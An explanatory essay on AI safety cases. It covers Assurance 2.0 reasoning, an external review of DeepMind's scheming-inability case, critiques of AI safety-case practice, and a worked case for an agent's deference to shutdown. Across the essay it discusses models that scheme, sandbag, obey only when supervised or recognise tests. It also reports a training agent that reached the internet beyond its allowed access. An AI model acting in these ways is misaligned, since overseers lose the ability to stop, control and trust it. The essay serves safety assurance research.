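A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the shutdown switch halts the agent within 35 seconds". The evidence might be a log of 500 drills. The argument is the reason the log supports the claim, for example that the drills ran on the same computers as real work and under the same load.

A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. If all the drills took place at night, when the computers were idle, the log could be accurate and still not support the claim. A drill that took two minutes would contradict the claim itself. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, authors and reviewers look for defeaters and record them. The author can answer one with new evidence, such as a drill at the busiest hour, or can narrow the claim. Someone must assess and accept the risk from any doubt that remains. Bloomfield and Rushby want cases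 to reach "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

Assurance 2.0 also asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence does not favor the claim over the alternative. Suppose the claim is that a model stops because the person instructing it has authority, and the alternative is that it stops only when supervised. A model of either kind would pass 10,000 supervised trials, so the ratio is 1, and more supervised trials would not change it.

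If the evaluators remove every sign of supervision they can think of, the supervision-dependent model might still have a 40% chance of noticing a trial. A pass would then have a ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5. Ten passes would have a ratio of about 9,500 if the trials were independent, but still only 2.5 if the model noticed one overlooked clue either in all ten trials or in none.

### Unable, prevented or trusted

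A developer can argue in three ways that a model will not cause some harm: the model is unable to cause it, safeguards prevent it, or people can trust the model not to. An inability claim needs evidence about what the model can do, and it may no longer hold once the model improves. A prevention claim, often called a control claim, has to hold even if the model is disposed to cause harm, as it did for Cofer's collision-avoidance system with a deliberately defective network. Feakins and colleagues note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published an outline of each kind of argument.

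An agent that can edit files and start programs can also continue after being told to stop, so a developer cannot claim inability for R as a whole. Guards support control claims about parts of R, but for the rest, the case for deference depends on trust in the model's disposition.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

One of the most explicit public safety cases avoids the question of disposition. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they argued was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

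1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows, and it would still hold if the case were wrong about one ability, as long as the evidence about the other was sound. However, the evidence for both came from tests of the model's behaviour, so the same weakness could affect both.

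*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the case by six people. Each worked on it about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then built their own description of the system and worked out four ways its use could lead to severe harm. Two reviewers went through every step looking for defeaters, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the parts of a case that matter most. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

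Many of the gaps the reviewers found were unclear terms. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the case, so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom work on Search, Android and Gmail.

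DeepMind also had not published a hazard analysis with the case, though it may have one internally. The reviewers therefore had to estimate how much rigour the case needed, and they concluded that the use was highly critical.

The reviewers also challenged the first premise. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers pointed to CrowdStrike's faulty software update of 2024, which involved no stealth but crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital, also without stealth, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

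Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold, and the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were both accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate harm. But the CrowdStrike incident shows that one change can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, and someone could make such a change on purpose. The premise needs better support than a comparison with employees.

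The behavioural evaluations were the main evidence about Gemini itself. The reviewers judged that these evaluations moderately confirmed that Gemini lacked expert stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked it in real use. Their judgement on situational awareness was similar. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, the hiding of abilities during tests. The reviewers did not publish numerical ratios because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the evidence overlapped.

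The reviewers judged the case as if it supported a decision to deploy, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. Robin Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, and their counter-case about evaluations relies partly on his earlier work with Rushby, so the review is not independent support for Bloomfield and Rushby's view that testing a black box is insufficient. The missing definitions are a more straightforward finding because any reader can check them.

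### Departures from established practice

Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, think the problem goes well beyond one case. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Aerospace engineers build the case throughout development, and successful tests are only one part of it. Safety cases for AI tend to concentrate on release, when the developer reports that tests found nothing unacceptable.

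They also criticise how some AI cases identify hazards. If only harm costing billions of dollars counts, it is unclear whether the same fault is a hazard when it does less damage. For R, a hazard log (a running list of hazards and what people have done about them) should include even a harmless failure, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to stop while writing a poem, because the next failure might do harm.

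Another complaint is that some assurance cases don't explain how their evidence supports their claims. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. A developer who wrote "the model defers" and attached 10,000 test results would make the same mistake. A reader could not tell whether the developer had considered and dismissed the effect of supervision or had never thought of it.

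The criticism about timing is slightly unfair to the early literature. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wanted developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted design and training as development. Even with records from the whole of development, it would still be difficult to infer a model's disposition from its training, so those records would be much weaker evidence for a claim of trust than similar records are for an aircraft.

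OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and Feakins and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a developer might accept what remains as residual risk. But those rates come from tests, and a model that had become better at recognising tests could show the same fall. The developer should treat this possibility as a defeater and answer it before deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

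Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases altogether because of how they affect people's thinking, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is reasonable, since someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good case involves collecting evidence about risk from the start, and that engineers already use the term "paper safety" for cases that serve only to approve a decision. Counter-cases are a practical remedy because they give someone the job of arguing that the model is unsafe.

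### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A sound assurance case offers little protection if the person who approves it doesn't understand it. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that AI tools can now produce consistent, fluent safety arguments without anyone grasping the system or its risks. People also tend to think they understand complicated things until they are asked to explain them step by step.

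Bloomfield proposes two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, argues that the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. It covers whether the argument is coherent, whether it rests on real evidence, and whether its simplifications are "true enough", an idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For R, a useful simplification is that a model responds either to authority or to supervision. A real model might respond to both, in proportions that vary by task, and the Understanding Basis would have to explain why ignoring this does not affect the decision.

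The second document is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which decision-makers set out what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. Others can then test that understanding. Bloomfield suggests giving reviewers a plausible but flawed argument from an AI tool to see whether they notice the flaw, or asking them to defend the case without the tool.

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the proposal on two scenarios in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. In one, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The team started from DeepMind's case and the April review, and took different roles to analyse the decision, which led them to revise it, the system and the safety argument. One difficulty they considered was that stopping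 the agent would not recall code in products that had already shipped. The other scenario was the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because the uncertainty and the stakes are much higher.

For the personal statement, the team devised tests of five abilities: to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The tests cover each ability for the decision, the way it is framed, the system in its setting and the safety argument, which makes 20 combinations. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so it is unknown whether they are practical, whether they detect shallow understanding, or whether people who pass make better decisions. The trial also had no comparison group working from an ordinary safety case.

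The idea would still be useful for R. An assessor could ask a decision-maker to predict what the model will do when an authorised person stops it and nobody seems to be watching, and to give the evidence for that prediction. An honest decision-maker would have to list "I do not know why it stops" as a gap. This would not make the model safer, but it would make it harder for the decision-maker to approve a dangerous use on the basis of 10,000 passed tests.

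### What developers do now

OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal it has not reached. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

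OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's practice in three stages. The outline below comes from a Japanese news report on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Real work by staff, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
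| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Each move to the next stage follows a safety review of the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so its safety argument at that stage rests mainly on control. Trust matters more once staff start using the model, which can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before then, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of real work with its coding tool, Codex. These replays should resemble real use more closely than invented dilemmas do, but they still provide evidence only about behaviour.

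OpenAI's account of an incident on 20 September is useful evidence about control. An agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the job.

OpenAI has also begun to admit outside assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Access matters a great deal for R because assessors who can only talk to a model cannot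 examine its training or its internals.

Other developers have taken similar steps. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models commit sabotage.

### A short case for R

Suppose a company wants to use an agent to write and test software on its own computers, which have a central shutdown switch. Following the April reviewers' advice, the company states the system, the setting and the duration in its main claim: "For the next six months, this version of the agent, with these tools, will violate R on fewer than one in 10,000 authorised instructions to stop." The claim needs at least these seven sub-claims:

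| Sub-claim | Evidence available | Evidence concerns | Strongest defeater | Support today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The switch halts the agent in time | Code review, coverage, drills | Mechanism of the switch, not the model | People decide too late | Good once someone decides |
| 2. The agent obeys R in trials | 30,000 trials without a failure | Behaviour | Judges miss subtle violations | Good for stopping, weaker for the rest of R |
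| 3. The trials are like real use | Lists of conditions, replays of real work, internal signs of test recognition | Behaviour and some mechanism | A condition nobody listed | Weak |
| 4. Training produced respect for authority | Data records, checkpoints, repeated runs | Training | Other dispositions fit the same record | Weak |
| 5. The agent stops because of authority | Steering experiments, partial circuits | Mechanism | Another cause in the part nobody has explained | **None sufficient**; can refute the claim but not establish it |
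| 6. The agent does not work against the instruction in other ways | Rules on programs, schedules and connections; monitoring of whole sequences | Behaviour | A harmful step that looks like ordinary work | Good for known, exact rules; **none beyond them** |
| 7. The other claims stay true for six months | Fixed weights, version records, repeated trials | Behaviour and records | New kinds of task | Good if little changes |

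A company that buys the agent may be unable to assess sub-claims 4 and 5, because the evidence belongs to the developer. Barrett and colleagues found in their August trial that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that developers do not currently provide one.

The numbers show why sub-claim 3 matters so much. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below one in 10,000, provided the trials resemble real use. Let *d* be the decision-maker's doubt about that, and suppose that if the doubt is justified, the agent fails every time in unsupervised use. The chance that it fails on an unsupervised instruction is then about

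(1 − *d*) × 0.0001 + *d*

With a doubt of 10%, the chance is 0.1001. Running a hundred times as many trials would lower it only to about 0.1000. To bring it below 0.001, the decision-maker would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the trials were representative, and none of the evidence in the table could justify that.

If the company only needs to stop the agent, the switch solves most of this problem. Suppose drills and code review support the claim that the switch fails at most once in 1,000 uses. If the agent ignores an unsupervised instruction one time in ten and the switch fails independently, both fail together about once in 10,000 times. The company can therefore roughly meet its target for halting the agent even if it is quite doubtful that the agent is disposed to obey. It would still have to show that someone would notice disobedience quickly, which is harder without supervision,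 and that the agent cannot affect the switch.

No similar calculation works for the rest of R. Using the switch cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as leaving a note that leads another agent to finish the job. The company can count violations of its exact rules, but it has no failure rate for acts those rules don't cover, and no safeguard independent of AI that would recognise them. Sub-claim 5 could fill this gap if someone established it and showed that the same respect for authority governs what the agent does before and after it stops. Nobody can do either at present, so the main claim fails.

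A reviewer could also write a counter-case that the agent defers only under supervision. If all the training examples and trials were supervised, the developer's evidence would fit the counter-case just as well. Unsupervised trials and steering experiments could weaken the counter-case but not rule it out.

The company could defend a narrower claim: "The switch halts the agent's output within 35 seconds of a decision to use it, conventional software enforces the listed rules, and the agent passed 30,000 trials under the stated conditions." This is mostly a claim of control, plus a test record. It might well be enough for software that people review before running it, but not for an agent with direct access to a power station's controls.

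The April reviewers recommend stating in advance what would invalidate a case. The list for this case should include a single unexplained refusal to stop in real use, a new tool that the rules do not cover, and any experiment in which suppressing the agent's recognition of tests makes it continue when told to stop. If any of these occurred, the company would withdraw the claim and restrict the agent's access until someone had found the cause.
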